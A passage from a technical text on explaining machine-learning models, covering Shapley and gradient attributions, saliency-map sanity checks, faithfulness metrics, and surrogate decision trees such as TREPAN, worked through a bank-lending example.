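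This failure is a worst-case result, so attributions might still work for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for functions f(x) = ax^n − x with a random coefficient a. They then trained networks on eight real datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at finding the direction of an effect and at detecting whether a feature mattered. LIME and simple gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

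Shapley values only divide up a prediction, but people also use them to forecast what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' outcomes. For such questions, they recommend testing the model directly. If the bank wants to know whether slightly lower debts would help applicant 4, it can lower them in 20 copies of her record and look at the model's predictions.

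### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. They ask how much a reader learns about the model f from one explanation, beyond what the prediction already shows. The reader starts with a class 𝓕 of functions that f could be. The prediction for x rules out every function that gives a different output there, leaving a set P. The explanation then rules out the functions in P that would not have produced it, leaving a set E that is smaller than P or equal to it.

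Ruling out a few functions isn't enough to make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues also require the remaining set to be less complex:

R_n(E) < R_n(P)

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, one draws n random cases x_1 to x_n, tosses a coin to give each a label σ_i of +1 or −1, and finds the function in the set that matches the labels best:

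R_n(E) = average of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i) over all g in E

If E can fit coin tosses as well as P can, the reader still can't narrow down how the model treats other cases.

To prove this for gradients, we can take the function in P that fits the coin tosses best and bend it inside a tiny region around x until it has the required gradient there. If the region contains none of the n cases, this doesn't change the fit. So if all differentiable functions are possible, a gradient is uninformative. SHAP uses outputs from much further away from x, but a similar argument works for deep decision trees, which can fit the n cases with leaves so small that they barely affect the SHAP values.

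The results depend on what the reader already knows about the model.

| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if f is known to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradient is bounded and changes slowly |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
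| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and some coverage is informative even for trees of any depth, and so is a counterfactual that is provably the nearest. Both guarantee the model's answer over a whole region. A gradient also becomes informative if the model's gradients are bounded and it comes with a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient changes within a given distance of x (local stability).

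Limiting a tree's depth makes its SHAP values informative. Knowing only that the model is a tree does not, even though trees are on the usual list of interpretable models. The same problem affects sums of one-feature trees. SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution for one applicant, but if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, their values at other inputs could be almost anything.

Günther and colleagues conclude that one can deduce nothing tangible from current local explanations without a guarantee of simplicity or stability. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

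The best reply is that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, so it is unfair to judge it by what it reveals about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues answer that the methods query the model at other inputs, and that nobody can judge an explanation in complete isolation, but this doesn't fully address the objection. Suppose the bank tells applicant 4 that it would have accepted her with repayments of 35% of income and everything else the same. That is a definite fact about the model, and she can act on it, even though it counts as uninformative for a large class of functions. Without a further assumption, she can't infer that 34% would also be enough, or that 35% would still be enough if her income changed slightly. So "nothing tangible" is too strong for the inputs a method has queried, though it is right for conclusions that go beyond them.

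Another reply is that trained networks may be much smoother than the worst functions in these proofs. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist. Their definition also measures only whether an explanation reveals anything, not how much. But SHAP did poorly on Bilodeau and colleagues' trained networks, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably make attributions useful. The wolf experiment shows that people can still learn something true from several explanations when a model relies on one crude cue.

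A developer could guarantee stability by limiting a tree's depth or a network's curvature. Measuring stability from inputs and outputs alone gives weaker evidence. Bodria and colleagues describe a measure that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio among similar cases. If a program tests only some of those cases, the model could still behave differently on the others.

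## Explanations computed from a model's internals

LIME and SHAP query a model at many altered inputs because they use only its outputs. If the bank owns its network, a program can also read the weights and calculate the gradient, which is how the output would respond to a tiny change in each feature. Backpropagation computes this for all the features in one backward pass through the network, from output to inputs. This saves the most computation for images, which can have more than 100,000 inputs. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on an image classifier. A gradient took 11 milliseconds per image, while LIME took 121 milliseconds even with only ten samples.

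### Gradients and integrated gradients

Write S(x) for the score that a network gives to one class. The simplest method, gradient saliency, reports the slope of that score for each feature:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For an image, colouring each pixel by its slope gives a saliency map. The slopes are also the weights of the linear model that best matches the network very close to x, so this method, like LIME, explains a network through a linear model.

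As the two rankings for applicant 8 showed, a slope is not a contribution. To estimate contributions, some methods multiply each slope by the value of its feature (gradient × input). This goes wrong even for one unit of a network:

f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

If x1 stands for heavy debts and x2 for late payments, and each is 0 or 1, f is the "and" rule from the previous section. At (1,1) the sum x1 + x2 − 1 equals 1, so both slopes are 1 and gradient × input gives each feature a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1. They would match the output if the slopes were the same all the way up from zero, but f stays flat until x1 + x2 passes 1.

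Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x̄ to x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

With the baseline (0,0), the line passes through the points (α, α), where f = max(0, 2α − 1). Both slopes are 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second half:

IG_1 = (1 − 0) × (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 0.5

IG_2 is also 0.5. The scores now add up to 1, the difference between f(1,1) and f(0,0).

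The "or" rule, min(1, x1 + x2), causes the opposite problem, called saturation. At (1,1) the output is already at its maximum, so both slopes are 0 and the features seem not to matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates saturation with an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle of the line and almost flat at the input. Integrated gradients includes the slope of the steep part.

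| Scores for x1 and x2 at (1,1) | "and" | "or" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives both totals correctly but, like Shapley values, does not distinguish between the two rules. The plain gradient does. The impossibility theorems give a general reason not to use integrated gradients to predict the effect of a small change.

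The scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank compares an applicant who has both problems with someone who has only heavy debts, so the baseline is (1,0). Under the "and" rule, late payments now get a score of 1 and debts get 0. For images the baseline is often black, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network relies on a dark shape. The line from baseline to input can also pass through impossible cases, such as an applicant with half a late payment.

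Two variants of the gradient are meant to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at certain units as it passes the gradient back through the network.

### Grad-CAM, the husky and the flute

Grad-CAM works with larger regions than single pixels. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids A^k. Each grid records where in the image the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM first calculates how strongly each grid affects the class score, by averaging the slopes over its Z cells:

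α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose one grid has a value of 4 in its top left cell and a weight of 0.5, another has a value of 3 in its bottom right cell and a weight of −0.2, and all other cells are 0. The weighted totals are 2 in the top left cell and −0.6 in the bottom right, so the map highlights only the top left corner. A program then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

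A map of this kind shows where the evidence is, but not how the network used it. Rudin gives the example of two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so neither can explain why the network would assign one label rather than the other. These are attention maps, but Rudin makes the same criticism of saliency maps in general, because they tend to highlight edges whatever the class. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see the problem.

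A map of where the cue is can be enough to explain a classification when the cue occupies its own part of the image, as the snow did in the wolf experiment, but not when the cue is a colour, as in the earlier example of sepia photographs. An easy precaution is to compute a second map for a wrong class and check whether it differs from the first.

### Tree ensembles

Gradients are useless for explaining trees because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The algorithm TreeSHAP instead uses the tree's thresholds and leaves to calculate exact Shapley values quickly. If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of the values for the single trees, and within a tree only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it. TreeSHAP's running time therefore grows roughly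 as T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves and D the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps, while going through every subset of 30 features would take about a billion.

"Exact" here refers to the arithmetic. TreeSHAP still has to fill in unknown features, and one common version does so by following both branches of a test, weighted by how many training records went each way. Suppose a tree computes the "and" rule by testing x1 first. Of 100 past borrowers, 40 have both problems, 40 have neither, 10 have only heavy debts and 10 have only late payments. The tree's expected output is 0.4 if nothing is known, 0.8 if only x1 = 1 is known, 0.5 if only x2 = 1 is known, and 1 if both are known. So for an applicant with both problems:

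φ_1 = ½ (0.8 − 0.4) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

φ_2 = ½ (0.5 − 0.4) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.15

Testing x2 first would swap the two values, as with the importance scores described earlier. Another version of TreeSHAP fills in unknown features from a set of real records and gives each feature 0.3 whatever the order of the tests. The bank should prefer this version if it wants to explain the classifier rather than the structure of one particular tree.

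A program that can read a forest's structure can also replace the whole forest with one tree that always gives the same output. Suppose three trees each test a single warning sign and vote on the outcome. To merge them, the program attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and a copy of the third to every leaf of that. The result has eight leaves, but the third vote doesn't matter when the first two agree, so six are enough. The merged tree has a fidelity of 1 on all possible inputs, which can't be guaranteed for a surrogate trained on sampled queries. However, the number of leaves can multiply with every added tree, so merging a large forest may produce a decision tree too big for anyone to read.

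The inTrees method, by Houtao Deng, produces a short, ordered list of rules that only approximates the forest. It collects the paths of all the trees as rules, removes conditions that hardly affect a rule's error, and then selects a small set of rules for the list. In its usual form, it scores rules against the real outcomes, not the forest's predictions, so the bank would have to measure the list's fidelity to the forest separately.

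Support vector machines classify a case by its weighted similarity to certain training cases, called support vectors. Some methods explain these classifiers by turning regions around the support vectors into rules.

### Randomizing the network

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the map each time. If the map barely changes, it can't help anyone debug the network.

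Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset. Guided backpropagation's maps did not change even when the network was fully random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomized many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they included the sign of each score, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are.

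In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of altering the weights. They trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorizing. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

### What later work found about the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise scores very well on the randomization test, because two independent noise maps have almost nothing in common. The test therefore favours methods with noisy maps, including plain gradients. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and checked whether the classifier's score fell as the map implied, guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

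They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should be blank in the map both before and after the top layers are randomized. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how fast their maps change, but it doesn't justify a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomized.

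The test images may explain that too. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, which is also the right thing to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore uses tasks in which the right answer differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one task, each input combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test. The paper shows this mainly with example maps, which are weaker evidence than similarity scores over many images, but one clear example is enough to refute the view that guided backpropagation never depends on the trained weights.

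Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One was to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. On one network this reduced the largest gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so the noise that averaging removes explains little of the difference. The other was to drop the comparison of maps and measure how much more disordered the scores become when the whole network is random:

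(disorder with random weights − disorder with trained weights) / disorder with trained weights

Disorder here means the entropy of a histogram of the scores. None of the ten methods was best on all the tasks, and none of their maps became as disordered as random scores.

Researchers still use the original test. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, Grad-CAM maps of apple images had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals after the final classifier was randomized, while SmoothGrad maps had 0.75. SmoothGrad fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 once earlier layers were randomized too. *FedXCrop* concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map comes from the image rather than from what the classifier learned. The high correlation may be weaker evidence for this if Binder and colleagues are right, because the earlier layers still had their trained weights at that point.

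*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines the calculation behind the map separately from the map itself, by measuring how much the routes along which a method passes the score back through the network change. After full randomization, the routes differed from the original ones about as much as those of unrelated random networks differ from each other. Yet on one image model, the map from a method proposed in the same work kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original map. So a method can depend on the weights at every step and still produce a map that doesn't show most of the difference, which is still a failure for someone who sees only the map.

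### Rankings that depend on the metric

Since nobody knows the correct map for a real network, researchers try to measure a map's faithfulness by changing the input. The deletion metric removes pixels in order, starting with those the map marks as most important, and gives a better score the faster the class score drops. The insertion metric adds the pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image and gives a better score the faster the class score rises.

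Guo and colleagues applied ten such metrics to 14 existing methods and a new one of their own. The table shows part of their results for a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The ranks exclude their own method because they trained it using these metrics.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Rank | Insertion (higher is better) | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
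| Integrated gradients | 0.078 | 1 | 0.368 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.088 | 2 | 0.367 | 11 |
| Gradient | 0.115 | 7 | 0.365 | 12 |
| LIME | 0.169 | 11 | 0.562 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.232 | 12 | 0.526 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.250 | 13 | 0.513 | 3 |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 0.285 | 14 | 0.507 | 4 |

The four best methods by insertion are the four worst by deletion. LIME had only ten samples per image, so its scores are weak evidence of how it performs in normal use, but that doesn't explain the reversal for the other three. Guo and colleagues average the ranks over all ten metrics to get a single winner, but that winner depends on the choice of metrics.

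A single metric can also rank methods differently depending on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods changed with the replacement, and proved that this happens even for linear models. Gradient × input and integrated gradients are optimal if the replacement is zero, but the plain gradient is optimal if the program adds random noise instead. The bank's linear model, score = repayments as a percentage of income + 5 × late payments, shows why. For applicant 8, setting repayments to zero lowers the score by 42, while setting late payments to zero lowers it by 10. But noise of a given size changes the score five times as much when added to late payments as when added to repayments.

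Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that most of the insertion score comes from images very unlike real ones. The stability may therefore reflect how the network treats such images.

*Playing the Network Backward* found that different explanation methods did best on different properties of explanations for the same model. Its own method was best at concentrating the map on the labelled object, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation was best on two of three faithfulness metrics, and the least sharply focused settings of its own method were the most stable under small changes to the image. Kernel SHAP did best on a test of whether the highest-scoring point lies on the object, partly because it gives every pixel in a patch the same score, and the test counts a hit if any pixel in the top patch lies on the object.

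*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting several metrics along with their disagreements. That is honest, but it doesn't tell the bank which explanation to send to an applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the metrics test different claims about the model, so the bank has to decide what its explanation is supposed to claim. Two of the metrics they compare are, for a set of features R that someone gives as the reason:

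sufficiency = score with all features − score with only R (lower is better)

comprehensiveness = score with all features − score without R (higher is better)

Suppose an applicant has a bankruptcy, late payments and heavy debts, and the network gives these invented risks of default.

| Problems the network is told about | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 0.9 |
| Only the bankruptcy | 0.6 |
| Only the late payments | 0.1 |
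| All except the bankruptcy | 0.8 |
| All except the late payments | 0.6 |

Lower sufficiency scores are better, so the bankruptcy is the more faithful explanation by that measure because it scores 0.3 and the late payments score 0.8. Higher comprehensiveness scores are better, however, and the late payments are more faithful by that measure because they score 0.3 and the bankruptcy scores 0.1.

American lenders face this choice because the law requires them to send refused applicants a notice of the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons, and found that the purpose of the notices justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. In the invented case, a regulator who asks whether the stated reason would have been enough for a high risk score should want to see the bankruptcy listed. The applicant would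 learn more from the late payments, because her risk would fall the most without them.

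## Extracting a decision tree by querying a network

Feature attributions and saliency maps explain one prediction at a time. The bank can use a decision tree as a surrogate to get a readable account of its whole network. If an ordinary learner grows this tree from past applicants, every test divides them into smaller groups, and the learner soon has to choose tests based on only a few records. TREPAN, a pedagogical method, avoids this by generating artificial applicants and using the network to label them.

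### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, call the network an oracle, because it can supply the class of any input. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Run the training records through the network and replace their true classes with its predictions.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where the tree could gain the most fidelity.
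4. Invent inputs that would reach this leaf, and query the network about them, until there are at least 1,000 cases.
5. Choose the test that best separates the network's classes, and replace the leaf with this test and two new leaves.
6. Query the network again to check whether each new leaf is finished. Go back to step 3 until all leaves are finished or the tree reaches its size limit.

TREPAN invents an applicant by drawing a value for each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data (its marginal distribution). The values must meet the conditions on the path to the leaf. If the path requires repayments above 40% of income, TREPAN draws the repayment value only from those above 40% and doesn't restrict the other features.

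Some paths contain a condition that an applicant can meet in several ways. Craven's thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), explains how TREPAN handles such conditions. Suppose 30% of applicants have two or more late payments, 10% have a past bankruptcy, and the path requires at least one of these. TREPAN picks one of the two to make true, with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of late payments, and draws the other at its usual rate. As a result, 15% of the invented applicants have both problems, although the correct share would be 8% if the two were independent.

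The order in which TREPAN expands leaves depends on a priority:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of all cases that reach leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.95, has a priority of 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that 10% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.60, has a priority of 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. The priorities of all the leaves add up to 1 minus the fidelity of the whole tree. Expanding the second leaf could therefore raise the tree's fidelity by up to four percentage points, compared with up to two for the first leaf.

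In practice, the order in which the tree grew mattered little. Craven also grew trees one level at a time, and their fidelity at a given size was about the same on all six classification datasets in the thesis. The main benefit of the priority order is that a user can stop growing the tree at any number of tests.

The tests are m-of-n rules, which are met when at least m of their n conditions hold. TREPAN starts with the single condition that separates the classes best, such as "two or more late payments". It then tries adding a second condition, such as repayments above 40% of income, and requiring either at least one of the two or both. It keeps the best version and continues while the separation improves. On a DNA dataset, trees with a single m-of-n test had higher fidelity than much larger trees that checked one condition at a time.

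TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when the network gives nearly all the inputs that reach it the same class. The original experiments required 95% confidence that at least 95% of those inputs shared a class. By the formula in the thesis, this takes 52 inputs in a row with the same class.

### The experiment on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from data. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, to recognize promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), to recognize protein-coding DNA, and to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They limited TREPAN to 15 tests per tree.

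| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of C4.5's tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in TREPAN's tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions in TREPAN's tree | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
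| Tests in C4.5's tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They also had fewer tests, though each test could contain several conditions. Craven and Shavlik argue from these sizes that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as C4.5's, but they didn't ask anyone to read the trees.

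The promoter tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of cases but was only three percentage points less accurate. With two classes, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree, and these figures imply that the tree was right in about 40% of the disagreements. Those cases lower the tree's fidelity even though it classified them correctly.

### Why the network's tree can beat the data's tree

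The heart dataset has 303 patients, of whom about 273 were available for training at a time. After four even splits, C4.5 would have about 17 patients left for choosing the next test, whereas TREPAN would still have at least 1,000 cases because it can generate more.

The network's labels may also be easier to learn from. Some borrowers default through bad luck, and a tree fitted to real outcomes may include tests just to pick them out. A network that hasn't memorized these borrowers will label them like others with similar records, so a tree fitted to its labels doesn't need those tests.

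The m-of-n tests alone don't explain the advantage. ID2-of-3, an algorithm that learns m-of-n trees from the data, reached only 74.6% on heart disease. The queries seem to matter, because when Craven switched them off and let TREPAN use only the relabelled training records, fidelity fell clearly on three of six datasets, including heart disease and promoters. Fidelity hardly changed on protein coding, where having 20,000 real examples made invented ones less useful.

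Craven chose the classification datasets because neural networks did better than tree learners on them. If the bank's network is no more accurate than a tree trained on the bank's lending records, there is little reason to expect TREPAN to produce a more accurate tree.

### Where the method breaks

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate applicants with combinations of features that no real applicant has. Suppose again that half of all applicants have heavy debts and exactly those applicants pay late. Half of the generated applicants will then have only one of these problems, and the tree may use its few tests to describe how the network treats them. SHAP has the same problem when it fills in features independently. On a dataset of telephone faults with many dependent features, TREPAN did considerably better without its queries. To reduce the problem, TREPAN re-estimates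 the distributions from the training records that reach each part of the tree, but in Craven's tests this barely changed the fidelity.

The size limit also limits how faithful the tree can be. The linear model from earlier predicts default when repayments as a percentage of income + 5 × late payments is above 40. A tree that checks one feature at a time needs a different repayment threshold for each number of late payments from 0 to 8. It uses nine tests to tell those numbers apart and nine more to apply the thresholds. No smaller tree of this kind gives the same answers, so a tree limited to 15 tests cannot match the model exactly, even though the model can be written on one line.

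Raising the limit can make the tree hard to read. When Craven repeated the promoter experiment with up to 31 tests and more queries, fidelity rose to 89.1%, but the trees contained 105.5 conditions on average, compared with 7 for C4.5's trees.

A tree's disagreements with the network aren't always important. A tree with four tests agreed with an elevator-control network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. In most of the remaining situations, the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. Craven suggests giving the tree a third class, "either", for such cases.

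Instability is a more serious problem. A tree learner picks the best test at each point, and if two tests are nearly tied, a slightly different sample can change the choice and everything below it. The bank could run the same extraction twice on the same network and get two trees with different reasons for refusing the same applicant.

### Later surrogates

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) addresses both the sampling and the instability. Its algorithm first describes the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. One cluster might hold applicants with heavy debts and late payments, and another those with neither, so the invented applicants are more realistic than TREPAN's. The algorithm then samples directly from the part of this mixture that reaches a given leaf.

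They prove that, under mild assumptions, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build with unlimited queries. This guarantees that the tree becomes stable as the number of queries grows, but not that it is close to the black box. To measure stability, they extracted ten trees from one random forest and counted how often two trees had the same test in the same position. With 2,000 samples per test, 52% of the tests matched, against 22% for an older method by Breiman and Shang. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%, so a third of the newer method's tests still differed between runs.

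Neither high fidelity nor stability guarantees the other. *φ-Table* (2025) repeatedly fitted linear surrogates to the same kinds of black box and found datasets where the weights stayed stable despite only moderate fidelity. On California house prices, fidelity was also moderate but the weights varied widely.

Bastani and colleagues examined a forest that predicts diabetes, and their tree exposed a flaw in it. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have helped them lower their risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed the same pattern in the forest and in the data. Using a surrogate in this way, to find possible flaws and then check for them in the black box itself, is much easier to justify.

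Programs that find optimal trees could also replace the step-by-step growth. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that such programs would work on a black box's outputs as well as on real outcomes. It also describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that takes a tree ensemble and finds the smallest single tree with identical outputs. Finding this tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble everywhere.

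In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) trained a boosted ensemble, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. The ensemble's accuracy was 85.1%. A surrogate tree of depth three, with at most eight leaves, gave the same answer as the ensemble on 92.1% of held-out cases. This agreement, called fidelity, ranged from 76.7% to 98.3% for depth-three surrogates on four credit datasets.

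The lowest figure came from a German credit dataset. Fitting a separate small tree around each applicant raised fidelity to 95.2%, but produced no rule for the opposite decision for 35% of applicants. State and colleagues explain that some of the invented neighbourhoods were too narrow to include both classes. A tree can match the black box in a one-class neighbourhood by always predicting that class, so part of the improvement may be trivial.

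State and colleagues also estimate fidelity for single rules, by sampling 10,000 points that satisfy a rule and querying the black box about each. The bank could include this estimate with the rule it gives an applicant, who would learn more from it than from an average over everyone. But the sampling is uniform, so it too ignores correlations between features.

A surrogate built by querying a model can also be a formula. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas that were weighted sums of features, thresholds and products of features. On average, these explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's formula, but they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's.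 For two neural networks, adding access to the weights raised the variation explained only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

### When a small tree exists

If a small surrogate has low fidelity, the search may have missed a better tree, or there may be none to find. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when one exists. Let c be the classifier to imitate and H the set of tests that a tree T may use. For a distribution P of inputs, the error is

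L_P(T, c) = probability that T(x) ≠ c(x)

which is 1 minus the fidelity. They call c approximable if, for every P and every ε > 0, some finite tree has an error of at most ε. They call it interpretable if one can also bound the depth of the tree in advance by a function of ε that works for every P, at least once ε is small enough.

One might expect many degrees of interpretability, with the required depth growing slowly for some classifiers and quickly for others. Bressan and colleagues prove that there are only three cases when the tests are simple enough (technically, when H has a finite VC dimension, as thresholds on single features and on weighted sums do):

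- For some distribution, trees can't get arbitrarily close to c.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close, but no bound on their depth works for every distribution.
- There is a constant κ such that a tree of depth κ or less is enough for every distribution and every ε.

Their example is a classifier that returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 and 0 outside. If the tree may test only the horizontal coordinate, it can't tell a point in the circle from one directly above it that is outside, so the first case applies. If it may test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can enclose the circle in a polygon. The closer the points are to the circle, the more sides the polygon needs, which is the second case. The third case applies if there is an empty margin around the circle, because a polygon whose sides lie within the margin makes no errors. The polygon needs eight sides for a margin of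 0.1 and 23 for a margin of 0.01.

The bank's linear model falls under the third case, because 18 tests reproduce it exactly. This depends on late payments being whole numbers. If the bank measured lateness on a continuous scale, many applicants could fall close to the sloping boundary, and a tree with single-feature tests would need more and more steps to follow it, which is the second case. Allowing tests on weighted sums would reduce the tree to a single test.

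The proof shows why there is no case in between. Suppose trees of some fixed depth d can always do slightly better than a coin toss, whatever the distribution. Then a majority vote among a fixed number r of such trees can classify any finite sample perfectly, and a large enough sample represents the whole distribution well. Merging the r trees, like the three voting trees earlier, gives a single tree of depth at most r × d, a bound that doesn't depend on ε. If no such d exists, then for every depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth don't reliably beat a coin toss, and these can be mixed into a single distribution for which any proposed bound fails.

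A tree of constant depth may still be far too large to read. Combining 21 trees of depth three in this way gives a depth of up to 63, and a full tree of that depth has about 9 × 10^18 leaves. On a computer, every feature has finitely many possible values, so the second case can't strictly occur, and the size of κ is what matters. The theorem gives no way to calculate κ for a particular network, and Bressan and colleagues leave open how to find the tree efficiently.

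## Extracting rules layer by layer

A tree grown from queries uses only the network's outputs. The hidden units hold more information, because each one responds to some combination of features. If a unit in the bank's network switches on for applicants who have heavy debts and pay late, a decompositional method can read that combination from the unit's weights, without testing the network on thousands of invented applicants. Combining the rules for single units into rules about applicants is the hard part, because the number of rules can multiply at every layer.

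### Rules for a single unit

A typical unit of the early 1990s multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is close to 1 if the sum is well above a threshold and close to 0 if it is well below. Suppose a hidden unit in the bank's network has a threshold of 1 and three inputs, each 0 or 1, with these weights:

- heavy debts: 2.1
- late payments: 1.9
- guarantor: −2.0

Subset search looks for conditions that push the sum above the threshold whatever the other inputs are. It starts with single conditions. Heavy debts aren't enough, because they bring the sum to 2.1 but a guarantor would lower it to 0.1. Late payments aren't enough for the same reason, and the absence of a guarantor adds nothing by itself. The search then moves on to pairs.

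| Conditions | Lowest possible sum |
| --- | --- |
| heavy debts, late payments | 2.1 + 1.9 − 2.0 = 2.0 |
| heavy debts, no guarantor | 2.1 |
| late payments, no guarantor | 1.9 |

Each pair of conditions is enough to determine the unit's output, so the unit gets three rules. A rule with all three conditions would be redundant. The pairs are minimal sufficient reasons, as with decision trees earlier, but for one unit's output instead of the bank's decision.

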